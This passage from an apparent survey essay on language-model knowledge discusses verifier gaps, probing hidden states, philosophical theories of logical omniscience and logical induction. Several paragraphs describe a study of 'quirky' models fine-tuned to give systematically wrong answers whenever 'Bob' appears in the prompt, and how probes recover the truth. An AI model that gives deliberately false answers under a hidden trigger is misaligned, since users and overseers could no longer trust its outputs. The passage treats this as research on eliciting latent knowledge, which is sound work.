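*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for a different quantity, the share of questions for which at least one of K samples is right minus the share for which the system selects a right one. This gap measures how often a model produces a right answer that the system fails to select.

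They sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the system chose an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First sample | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver (33 weak verifiers) | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver combines 33 open models that each score answers unreliably. To weight them, it estimates each one's accuracy, mostly from how often they agree. Two models that each judge answers correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of answers, so the agreement rate can help estimate accuracy even when nobody has graded the answers. Weaver also uses correct labels for 1% of the questions. The independence assumption is doubtful on hard questions, where models tend to make the same mistakes.

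The gain from 68.4% to 87.7% came from a system of 34 models, so it is poor evidence of what Llama knows. Self-verification did slightly worse than taking the first sample, which suggests that a model may produce correct answers it can't pick out. Also, three of the four tests are multiple choice, where 100 samples can easily include the right option by luck.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a simple rule for how much an imperfect verifier helps. If its scores have a correlation of ρ with the true quality of the answers, choosing the highest-scoring of N samples gets a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect verifier would get. In a simulation with 4,096 samples and ρ = 0.5, the fraction was 50.2%. If quality follows a bell curve, a perfect verifier would match the imperfect one's gain with fewer than 20 samples.

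### Does recognizing an answer count as knowing it?

One objection is that whoever suggests the candidate answer supplies most of the information. Suppose 1,000 people are equally likely to have written a book. Naming the author takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, while answering "yes" or "no" to one suggested name takes at most one bit.

A model could produce the author by checking all 1,000 names, but only if it rarely accepts a wrong one. If it accepts 1% of wrong names, it will accept about 10 of them along with the right one. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to 11 supplies about 6.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify the author. GPT-5.4 accepted 12% of altered basketball scores. At that rate, it would narrow 1,000 possible scores to about 120, which supplies only about 3 bits.

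Questions about spouses are even more demanding, because there are about 8.2 billion people. A model that wrongly accepted one person in a million would be left with over 8,000 candidates. The probe in *Inside-Out* only had to score the correct answer above the wrong answers that turned up in 1,000 samples. These were hard to reject, because they were plausible enough for the model to generate, but they were few compared with all the possible answers.

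Limiting the possible answers also gives the model information. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) allowed models to output only names from a fixed set. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. They attribute the gain to wording, since strict grading marks a correct answer wrong if it uses an unexpected form of the name. But the restriction also prevents every wrong answer outside the set, which may explain some of the gain.

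A model can also appear to recognize an answer by eliminating the others. A model that has never heard of an author may know that all the other candidates died before the book came out, and so rank the right name first, with K = 1, without having stored any link between the book and its author. Gekhman and colleagues accept that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't imply knowing the right one, but reply that ranking all the candidates for a question is much more likely to reflect knowledge than judging single answers. Ruling out hundreds of names would take a lot of knowledge, but ruling out a handful might not.

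#### Whose knowledge a probe measures

Another problem is that a trained probe might learn facts from its own training data. In *Inside-Out*, this data was 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues removed any that also appeared in the test. They also made sure that if a training question asked who someone was married to, that person was not the answer to a test question. Halving the training data hardly changed the results, as we would expect if the probe had learned to read hidden states rather than memorized facts.

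The probe could still have learned general hints, such as what a plausible record label looks like. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show how well a probe can do with such hints. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that used another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes that used the model's own. The models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so a signal of difficulty in one model also predicts the others' results. Where two models' results differed, probes that used the model's own hidden states did about 5% better on factual questions and no better on mathematics.

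This result doesn't transfer directly to *Inside-Out*, where the probe compared answers to the same question, so a general sense of the question's difficulty could not help. But it suggests a useful control, training the same kind of probe on another model's hidden states. If that probe ranked the answers equally well, the ranking would reflect what many models have in common, or hints in the answers themselves, and would reveal little about this model in particular.

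The best evidence that probes can find a model's own knowledge comes from models trained to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one task, the model judged whether a sum was right, and for Bob it accepted a sum only if the first digit of the total was one too high.

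When probes trained only on prompts with Alice were used on prompts with Bob, the best method recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training data. The model answers correctly for Alice, which is independent evidence that the model itself has the knowledge, whereas the probe is the only evidence in the case of Gemma and the Volvo bus.

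#### The case for counting recognition

In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person can't produce a word but recognizes it at once when someone else says it. We would normally say that this person knew the word all along and had trouble recalling it. Psychologists and linguists also separate understanding from production, since people understand many words they rarely or never use. If recognizing an answer is a fair standard of knowledge for people, a model that reliably picks out "Volvo Buses" knows who made the bus, even if it gives a different answer when asked.

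Recognition can still count as knowledge despite the bits argument. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue also needs another person to supply it, and we credit them with knowing it because they can reject other names. Recognition is therefore better evidence of knowledge when it excludes close alternatives, and there is some evidence that models are weak at excluding them. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version during training, the models began to state the new answer but still confirmed both, having seen nothing that contradicted the old one.

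GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with the American music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the given position in a neighboring week than another random top-ten song. A model that confirms both the right song and the previous week's associates the songs with the position, but doesn't know which one held it that week.

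## Philosophical accounts of knowledge as access under conditions

Gemma 2 9B usually answers "BMW" when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, but when it judges possible answers one at a time, it gives "Volvo Buses" the higher score. It can use a piece of information for one task but not for another. Philosophers have described the same limitation in people, mostly while trying to solve a puzzle about belief called the problem of logical omniscience.

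### Why everyone seems to believe every theorem

Philosophers often describe someone's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could be. If she is unsure whether it is raining, the set contains some worlds with rain and some without. She believes a proposition if it is true in every world in her set. With B for that set, and P for the set of all worlds where some proposition is true,

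she believes P if and only if B ⊆ P

Suppose she believes P, and P entails Q. Then B ⊆ P and P ⊆ Q, so B ⊆ Q, and she believes Q too. Belief is therefore closed under entailment. A mathematical theorem is true in all possible worlds, so B is a subset of the worlds where it is true, whatever B contains. On this account, everyone believes every theorem, and a child who has never heard of prime numbers believes that 8,051 is 83 × 97.

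The argument needs four assumptions: that a person believes exactly what is true in every world in some set, that logic holds in those worlds, that each person has only one such set, and that someone who doesn't accept a sentence doesn't believe what it expresses. The proposed solutions differ mainly in which of these assumptions they drop.

Robert Stalnaker, the philosopher who did most to defend this picture of belief, had a reason for keeping the first two. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) explains that for him, to believe P is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if P. A fuel gauge works similarly. If its needle is in the red only when the tank is less than a quarter full, then it is in the red only when the tank is less than half full, even though the gauge does no reasoning. Closure under entailment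 comes from what it is for a state to carry information, and it implies nothing about skill in logic.

The idealization is useful for describing what information a state carries, regardless of how the mind stores or processes it. It does no harm when we explain why someone took an umbrella, but it is useless for explaining reasoning, because an agent who already believes every consequence of her beliefs has nothing to work out.

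It also leads to bad advice. In an example from *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and the answer is on a note within Watson's reach. Watson should look at the note. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, which means Watson is already certain of the answer and looking would be wasted effort. By the same reasoning, a language model should never spend tokens on a mathematics problem.

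### Stalnaker's two repairs

One of Stalnaker's repairs is to say that someone who seems not to know a necessary truth actually doesn't know that a certain sentence expresses one. Some failures fit this account. In *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post, Schwarz imagines saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" while walking around in a T-shirt. He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so he lacks only a fact about the Fahrenheit scale.

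Stalnaker saw that this repair wasn't enough. A logic student may know that every axiom of a system expresses a truth and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. Those two facts about sentences entail that every theorem expresses a truth. If her beliefs are closed under entailment, she must know of each theorem that it expresses a truth, but she doesn't.

He therefore also gave up the assumption that each person has a single set of worlds. A mind can be fragmented, with several belief states that guide behavior in different situations. Each state is closed under entailment, but a conclusion that needs premises from two states may be in neither. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained the inconsistency by saying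 that his beliefs about the street and the railroad belonged to different fragments, which never guided his behavior at the same time.

### Access tables

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turned fragmentation into a way of describing minds. Their example in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) is Jack, whose neighbor Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she's the person in 23-H. Asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he scratches his head. No list of Jack's beliefs can predict both reactions, because the two questions concern the same fact. An access table can, because it lists the information available under each condition:

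| Condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Given a name, asked for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Given an apartment, asked for the name | nothing relevant |

In the full theory, each row contains a probability function that obeys the usual laws of probability, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected value according to the row for her current situation.

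Jack's difficulty resembles GPT-5's. Without thinking, the model recalled more facts when asked direct questions than when asked reversed ones. Elga and Rayo also give an example of a generator–verifier gap in humans. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "MT" but would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is one.

Elga and Rayo think it is right to ascribe a belief when the whole table predicts enough of the behavior that people associate with that belief, so a single row isn't enough to show a belief. While the puzzle solver is stuck, the row that guides her gives a low probability to "dreamt" being a word that ends in "MT", since otherwise she would write it down, but she doesn't believe that it isn't one. Similarly, Gemma's row for immediate answers doesn't show that it believes BMW makes the bus.

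The table also doesn't show where information comes from. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only about how soon a book arrives, not whether it was in the warehouse or printed on demand. So an access table treats a model that stored the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk the same as one that quickly infers it. This is convenient for predicting answers, but it leaves out the distinction between recall and inference that Calderon and colleagues tried to measure.

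### Obvious consequences, one step at a time

A theory that allows ignorance of logic still needs some standards. Someone who understands the word "and" shouldn't think that "it is sunny and windy" is more probable than "it is sunny". It is tempting to require that a person respect every obvious entailment and leave her free to miss the others. Elga and Rayo show that no single assignment of probabilities can meet that requirement. Let q be the assignment, and take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. Respecting each link means that

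q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if it takes a long proof to see that A₁ entails Aₙ.

Their solution spreads the obvious entailments across the rows of the table. In each condition, some sentences are salient, meaning that the agent is attending to them. She must respect only the consequences that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" as they apply to these sentences. When she attends to new sentences, the logical facts about them become available to her, and the row for that condition includes them.

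For example, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, with S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

Watson at first thinks the sentence may well be true. Then he considers "S" and "not W" and works out when "S and not W" is true. Next he sees that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is, and later that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The sentence therefore requires both sun and wind but also rules out having both. Its probability in every row is now zero, and Watson declines the bet.

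Elga and Rayo count attending to part of a sentence as an action, so Watson can use their theory to decide whether thinking is worthwhile. If he gives the sentence a probability of 0.5, taking the bet at once has an expected profit of 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45. If he first works out the truth for certain, he wins £95 half the time and otherwise loses nothing, which averages £47.50. Thinking is therefore worthwhile if it costs him less than £2.50. They acknowledge a threat of regress, since comparing these figures also takes thought.

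### An access table for a language model

A table for a language model can have a row for each way of asking it a question. The probabilities below are invented, but experiments have used all three conditions.

| Condition | Factors of 8,051 | Bassist of Love and Money |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | "prime" 0.7, 83 × 97 almost 0 | Bobby Paterson 0.05 |
| Answer after 500 thinking tokens | 83 × 97 0.95 | Bobby Paterson 0.6 |
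| Immediate judgment on a supplied answer | accepts 83 × 97 0.9 | accepts Bobby Paterson 0.95 |

The table resolves the apparent contradiction in a model that calls 8,051 prime but accepts 83 × 97 as its factors. It also shows that the conditions can't be ranked from less access to more, since thinking helps more with the number and a supplied answer helps more with the name. Davidson and colleagues found a similar difference in a real model, GPT-5.4. More reasoning effort hardly improved its recall of basketball scores, but it did better when it only had to judge a score.

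Elga and Rayo's theory assumes a perfect memory, so Watson's logical discoveries enter every row of his table and stay there. A language model doesn't fit that assumption. When it writes "83 × 97 = 8,051" in its chain of thought, every later pass that reads the text can use the result, so even an immediate answer would now be right. In a new conversation, the weights are the same but the text is gone, so the original table applies again. Thinking changes the table permanently only if developers train the model on the result.

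### What a fragment still contains

Bjerring and Tang object that fragmentation only confines logical omniscience to smaller areas. Suppose that in one fragment, an agent understands some premises, knows that they are true, and knows the inference rules needed to derive a conclusion C from them. The premises are true and the rules are reliable in every world in the fragment, so the first derived sentence is also true in every world, then the next, and so on to C. The agent therefore knows C, however long the derivation is. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to yield extremely complex conclusions.

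If a premise and the rule it needs are never in the same fragment, as a defender could claim, then nothing ensures that someone who accepts "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will conclude that there are many fountains in Rome. Fragmentation this extreme would lose the minimal competence that Elga and Rayo set out to preserve.

The defender can also distinguish the general rule from its instances. A student might know that, for any sentences A and B, the truth of "A" and "if A, then B" guarantees the truth of "B", but fail to see that a particular pair of sentences fits the pattern. Bjerring and Tang reply that people who miss this usually don't grasp the form of the sentences, but this student understands them fully.

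Elga and Rayo have a more promising answer, because their rule covers only salient sentences. Bjerring and Tang doubt that salience can be so selective. If someone attends to S₁, S₂ and "S₁ and S₂", it is hard to see why "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)" should not be salient too, since it has no new parts. This objection isn't decisive, because attention could fade gradually as sentences get longer, with no natural cutoff. But if it does, limited attention explains the failure, and dividing the mind into fragments adds little to the explanation.

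Evidence from language models supports the objection more directly than evidence from people does. In the *Physics of Language Models* experiment with three birth years, models that answered immediately did no better than guessing, even though the prompt contained every premise and nothing kept the premises in separate fragments.

### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Mattias Skipper's alternative is a dynamic account, which describes an agent by what she believes now and what she could come to believe by reasoning. It does not divide her beliefs into fragments. The formula ⟨n⟩Bφ means that some chain of n reasoning steps would lead her to believe φ. If she believes the premises of an argument, and φ follows from them by n applications of rules she has mastered, then ⟨n⟩Bφ is true, whether or not she already believes φ.

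This avoids the problem with chains of obvious entailments, because the steps add up. If B is one step from A and C is one step from B, then C is two steps from A, and a limit of one step excludes it. Their model also allows impossible worlds, in which some sentences are true but their consequences are not, and a reasoning step adds a consequence to each world. Elga and Rayo regard an account of this kind as a serious rival and suggest that their own rule for thinking could supply the constraints such an account needs.

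An index n for reasoning steps is similar to an inference budget measured in thinking tokens. But an agent may not be able to find a short chain of steps even when one exists. If any chain counted, someone who can multiply would be only a few steps from the factors of the large numbers used in encryption, though nobody can find those factors in practice. The index has to count the steps that the agent's own method would take, as Halpern and colleagues require for algorithmic knowledge. For example, trial division by primes takes 23 steps to find the factors of 8,051.

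### Access or ignorance

Schwarz thinks that models of this kind, which use impossible worlds, describe the wrong failure. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. It is hard to say what impossible situation he thought might be real, because he knew that the bishop could move to the relevant square, which replies he would have, and what would follow each of them. An explanation of the checkmate would tell him nothing new. His other example is explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b = 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew each step. The problem in such cases, he writes, is "one of access, not ignorance".

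He finds fragmentation more promising but still too crude. People can typically put together two or three facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of don't explain why. He suggests that the mind has to retrieve information in a particular format from a store that holds it in many formats. The conversion may be too hard, or the store may be poorly indexed.

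*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* develops a similar idea into an argument that fragmentation is the wrong explanation. It starts with a machine, described by Stalnaker, that takes two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together, their states determine whether the sum is even, but nothing in the machine responds to that. Adding a third component, C, which compares A and B, makes the output depend on whether the sum is even. The machine gains access to the information because its processing changes, and explaining this doesn't require divided beliefs.

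The paper defines a system as having access to information, in a given condition and for a given behavior, if the system is disposed to make that behavior depend on the information in that condition. This definition also works for mathematics. The sum of 1,571 and 1,591 can't be odd, but the system could receive two numbers whose sum is odd. The relevant information is therefore whether the sum of the current inputs is even, which can vary.

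If a language model correctly says that 8,051 is composite, that answer is weak evidence by itself that the model can tell whether a number is prime, because a model that called every odd number composite would give the same answer. The model has access to whether a number is prime only if it would have answered differently for 8,053, which is prime.

To answer Bjerring and Tang, the paper describes another machine, which takes two formulas and applies an inference rule to the first until it produces the second or runs out of time. It can derive s₂ from s₁, and s₃ from s₂, but run out of time deriving s₃ from s₁. Its rules and beliefs stay the same, so only the length of the derivation explains the failure.

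### Which explanation fits a network

This timed machine closely resembles a language model with limited computation. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to produce an immediate answer, and a chain of thought gives it more time. Processing limits explain why He and colleagues' networks could compose more rotations when they had more layers. To explain this by fragmentation, we would have to suppose that the networks held the rotations in different belief states, even though all the rotations were in the same input.

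Processing also explains some failures on reversed questions. The link between a band and its bassist may be in the weights, but the network can't easily get from the bassist to the band, much as a phone book contains all the numbers but is slow to search by number.

Fragmentation fits better when a model gives conflicting answers in different contexts. Mallen and colleagues' models answered correctly for Alice and made systematic errors for Bob. More processing time wouldn't reconcile the two, because the extra processing wouldn't go toward combining them. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of lineups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. An access table records which face she gives in each situation, which we would leave out if we just called her confused.

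*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that Lewis's street and railroad are not a similar case, despite appearances. If one fragment contained "Nassau Street runs east–west" and "the street and the railroad are parallel", closure would add "the railroad does not run north–south". Lewis should then act on that belief in some situation, but there need not be any such situation. This problem does not arise if he simply hadn't drawn the conclusion.

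The two approaches are compatible if access tables are purely descriptive. Elga and Rayo intend their tables to be neutral about mental architecture, so that one table could fit creatures with very different brains. Problems arise when each row is required to be logically closed or perfectly coherent. Without that requirement, the table records which answers a model gives under each budget, and the study of layers, tokens and stored facts explains why it gives them.

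A system's processing can also carry information that appears in no row of the table. In Stalnaker's machine with all three components, A still registers whether the first number is even, but the machine's output never depends on that alone. Similarly, a probe may find an answer in a network's hidden states that no prompt brings out. According to the paper, changing the machine so that it could act on A's information would produce a new system. On that view, finding the answer with a probe shows only that part of the model carried it, not that the original model had access to it.

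### What makes a step obvious

Both the access table and the dynamic account depend on a notion of an easy step. Bjerring and Tang treat an entailment as obvious if it takes one application of a basic rule. Elga and Rayo's formal rule is sometimes too demanding even for people. If a card player attends to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart", the rule requires her probability for "an ace or a heart" to be exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52, but we would forgive her for getting it slightly wrong. Elga and Rayo accept this and expect the real boundary for people to be too messy for a concise formula.

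Counting rule applications is a poor measure of how hard an inference is for a network. Two-hop questions take the same number of steps whether the intermediate answer is a country or a year, but models did far better when it was a country. An eight-layer network from He and colleagues composed 110 rotations in one pass, which would take a person 109 multiplications. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points to work by Solaki and colleagues that assigns inference rules different levels of difficulty based on experiments with people, but networks would need a separate set of difficulty levels.

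If we instead call a step obvious for a model when the model gets it right in a single pass, then "the model failed because the step wasn't obvious" means only that the model failed. The definition becomes informative when measurements on some questions predict results on others. For example, the number of layers that one round of Pollard's rho takes should predict how many rounds fit in a pass, which researchers can check.

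Training changes the measurements because it can make steps obvious that weren't before. The chess networks, for example, learned to judge a move in one pass instead of by search. Elga and Rayo give each agent a fixed rule for what is obvious in each condition, so for a language model, that rule applies only to one version of the weights.

### How finely to divide the conditions

If every prompt is its own condition, a table can fit any behavior, and it merely lists what the model did. Elga and Rayo therefore ask for conditions that are fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them systematically.

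Requiring each row to be coherent tends to divide the conditions more finely. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, their models confirmed both the old answer and the new one. A coherent row for "judgment on a supplied answer" cannot give a high probability to two incompatible answers. The row would have to split into one condition for each answer, and the table would lose most of its value. For language models, dropping the coherence requirement seems better than adding rows.

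A more practical limit is to give a condition its own row only if doing so improves predictions for questions that weren't used to build the table. Direct and reversed questions need separate rows for GPT-5 without thinking. With thinking, the gap between them nearly closed, so a single row would predict nearly as well. A row for each kind of filler text would probably predict little about new prompts, because Baherwani and colleagues found that the same filler could hurt a model in one prompt and help it in another.

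A formula can also replace a long list of questions. Ward and colleagues describe a model's immediate answers with two numbers, a time horizon and a slope, which together predict its success rate on questions of any length. But these numbers don't show which individual facts the model can recall.

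## Logical induction and beliefs indexed by time

Accounts that count reasoning steps treat belief as all or nothing, so they give no probability that 8,051 is prime for someone who has done only some of the divisions. The density of the primes gives a rough starting probability. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 8,051 is about 8.99, a reasonable probability before any division is 1/8.99, or about 0.11.

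Each division that leaves a remainder raises this figure. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two-thirds are not divisible by 3, and so on, while a prime of this size passes every one of these tests. Bayes' rule then gives

P(prime | no divisor found) ≈ (1 / ln N) / [(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5)…]

with one bracket for each prime tried.

| Divisions done | Probability that 8,051 is prime |
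|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 0.42 |
| By the first 5 primes, up to 11 | 0.54 |
| By the first 11 primes, up to 31 | 0.73 |
| By the first 22 primes, up to 79 | 0.89 |
| By the 23rd prime, 83 | 0 |

So someone who glances at the digits and guesses "prime" is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. After 22 divisions, the false statement that the number is prime looks eight times as probable as it did at the start, and the next division refutes it. More thinking can raise confidence in a falsehood before correcting it, even when every step is right. This differs from the case of real models that get worse with longer chains of reasoning, which sometimes happens because they make mistakes or get distracted.

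The formula is only a heuristic, because it treats divisibility by different primes as independent. For 8,053, it gives a 0.91 probability of being prime after all 24 divisions, even though those divisions prove that it is prime. The probability it gives after 22 divisions is also too low. Between 7,500 and 8,500, only three composite numbers (7,921, 8,051 and 8,383) have no factor below 83, compared with about 110 primes. Someone who knew this would have been about 97% sure that 8,051 was prime, and so more confident in a false claim than someone using the formula.

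### Why the laws of probability ask too much

The laws of probability require even someone who hasn't tried dividing 8,051 to be certain that it isn't prime, just as they require Watson to be certain of the answer to Moriarty's puzzle. The traditional argument for these laws is that someone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a person who pays 89 cents for a ticket worth $1 if 8,051 is prime is also certain to lose, since 8,051 can't be prime. By this standard she is irrational, even though she just hasn't finished dividing. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) weaken the betting test by considering only bettors with limited computation and faulting beliefs only if such a bettor could win an unlimited amount against them.

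### The criterion

A **deductive process** releases proven statements over days numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dₙ is the finite set of all statements it has released by day n. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

On day n, the reasoner gives each statement φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability for φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its own price. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the prices in a spreadsheet with a row for each statement and a column for each day. They have the reasoner write its prices down to separate what it already knows from what it could infer with more computation. For example, most people know that "1 + 1 is even", but they have to count the ones to judge the same claim about a much longer sum.

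A **trader** is a program that bets against these prices. Each day it produces a rule for how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to that day. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some power of n. On day n, its holdings have a value under each way of labeling statements true or false that agrees with Dₙ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, over all days and labelings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a **logical inductor** if no efficient trader exploits it.

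Suppose a reasoner prices "8,051 is prime" at 89 cents every day forever, and a trader sells it one share a day. If the deductive process refutes the statement on day t, the trader has risked at most 11 cents a share by then, or 0.11t dollars in total. After day t, every share it has sold is certain to be worthless, and it earns 89 cents a day forever. A logical inductor must therefore lower this price towards 0 at some point. But if the price stays at 89 cents for only 22 days, the trader's profit is limited to 22 × $0.89 = $19.58, and a bounded profit doesn't count as exploitation.

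Traders can also profit from statements that nobody settles. Suppose neither φ nor ψ has a proof, but "φ or ψ" does. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labeling.

### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction starts by listing all the efficient traders, which it does by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and ignoring any program that runs past its limit.

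The next step merges the traders into one. On day n, the combined trader includes the first n traders on the list. A budget rule shrinks a trader's bets so that it can never lose more than b dollars, and the combined trader includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget b. The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b). If every copy lost its whole budget, the total loss would be

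Σ 2^(−k−b) × b = 2

dollars, summed over all k and b. So if any one trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader would collect a fixed fraction of its unlimited winnings, lose at most $2 on the rest, and exploit the prices too.

The reasoner then has only one opponent, the combined trader, and can compute that trader's strategy before setting the day's prices. Consider a function that takes any set of prices and, for each statement, adds the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this function leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either leaves a statement alone, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing, so it can't make money. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most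 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The trader's total gain is then less than $1, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the reasoner.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if the trades change continuously with the prices, so the definition of a trader requires this. Without the requirement, some statements would have no safe price, such as one that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would win at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do nothing at some price in between.

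The search for prices is by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### What follows from the criterion

The price of each statement converges to a limit. If a price kept moving below 40 cents and back above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time with limited risk. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement that the theory refutes. The limit is therefore logically omniscient about the theory, but on any given day some theorems are still priced below 1.

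A much simpler program could reach 1 on every theorem by pricing everything at 0 until a proof arrived. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1

however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. The statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write and may take ages to check. Its price on day n still approaches 1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying such shares for less than $1 and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could have come to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. The chess networks that learned to judge moves without search gained something similar from training.

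The probabilities a logical inductor assigns to "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" also come to sum to about 1, long before anyone can run the program. Elga and Rayo require this sort of coherence in every row of an access table, while a logical inductor acquires it only over time.

When no efficient method can find a pattern, the prices approach frequencies. Take the digits of π at positions too remote to compute. If no efficient method, even one that uses the reasoner's prices, can pick out a subset of these digits in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten, then the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 0.1. When the deductive process reaches that digit, the price goes to 0 or 1. The digits of π appear to be unpredictable in this way, but nobody has proved it.

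Primes behave differently, because testing the number n by trial division takes at most about √n steps. An efficient program can therefore write "n is prime" or "n is not prime", whichever is true, for each n in turn. These statements are all theorems, so a logical inductor's day-n price for the nth statement approaches 1 as n grows. In the long run, it wouldn't follow the heuristic from 0.11 up to 0.89 and down to 0 for each new number. But this guarantee begins on some unspecified day, which may come after day 8,051, so it implies nothing about the price of "8,051 is prime" on day 8,051.

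A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. For statements such as "on day n, the price of φₙ is between 0.6 and 0.7", the statement's own price on day n approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, except when φₙ's price is very close to one of the endpoints. The inductor can handle self-referential statements too. If a statement is equivalent to "this statement's price on day n is below 0.8", its price converges to 0.8, so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below.

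A logical inductor's beliefs about its future beliefs are also consistent. In the long run, today's price equals the price it expects to give on a later day. The heuristic for primes has the same property. Before anyone divides a number near 8,051 by 2, the probability that it is prime is 0.11. The division is equally likely to raise this to 0.22 or lower it to 0, so the average is still 0.11. The increases for 8,051 were not a sign of bias, because at each step the probability for some other numbers would have dropped to 0.

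Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that this property alone doesn't amount to trust. A reasoner might give a statement a probability of 0.5 and be certain that it will later work out the truth and believe the opposite, yet its expected later probability would still be 0.5. They therefore prove a further result, roughly that if a logical inductor learned that it would later give a statement more than 95%, it would give it at least about 95% now. Similarly, someone who learned that her probability that 8,051 is prime would reach 0.89 after 22 divisions should move to 0.89 at once. She would be wrong about 8,051, but the rule would work well over many numbers.

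### What carries over to a language model

A logical inductor's probability for a sentence φ is its price for φ on a particular day, such as day 10 or day 10,000, or in the limit. We can describe a language model's beliefs the same way, with the inference budget in place of the day. Let P_b(φ) be the probability that a model gives φ with budget b. Each budget then works like a row in an access table.

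In logical induction, days come in order and each one includes all the theorems released earlier, but a model's reasoning budgets can't always be ranked this way. A model also has nothing that clearly corresponds to the limit, since its chains have a maximum length and its answers may keep changing up to that point.

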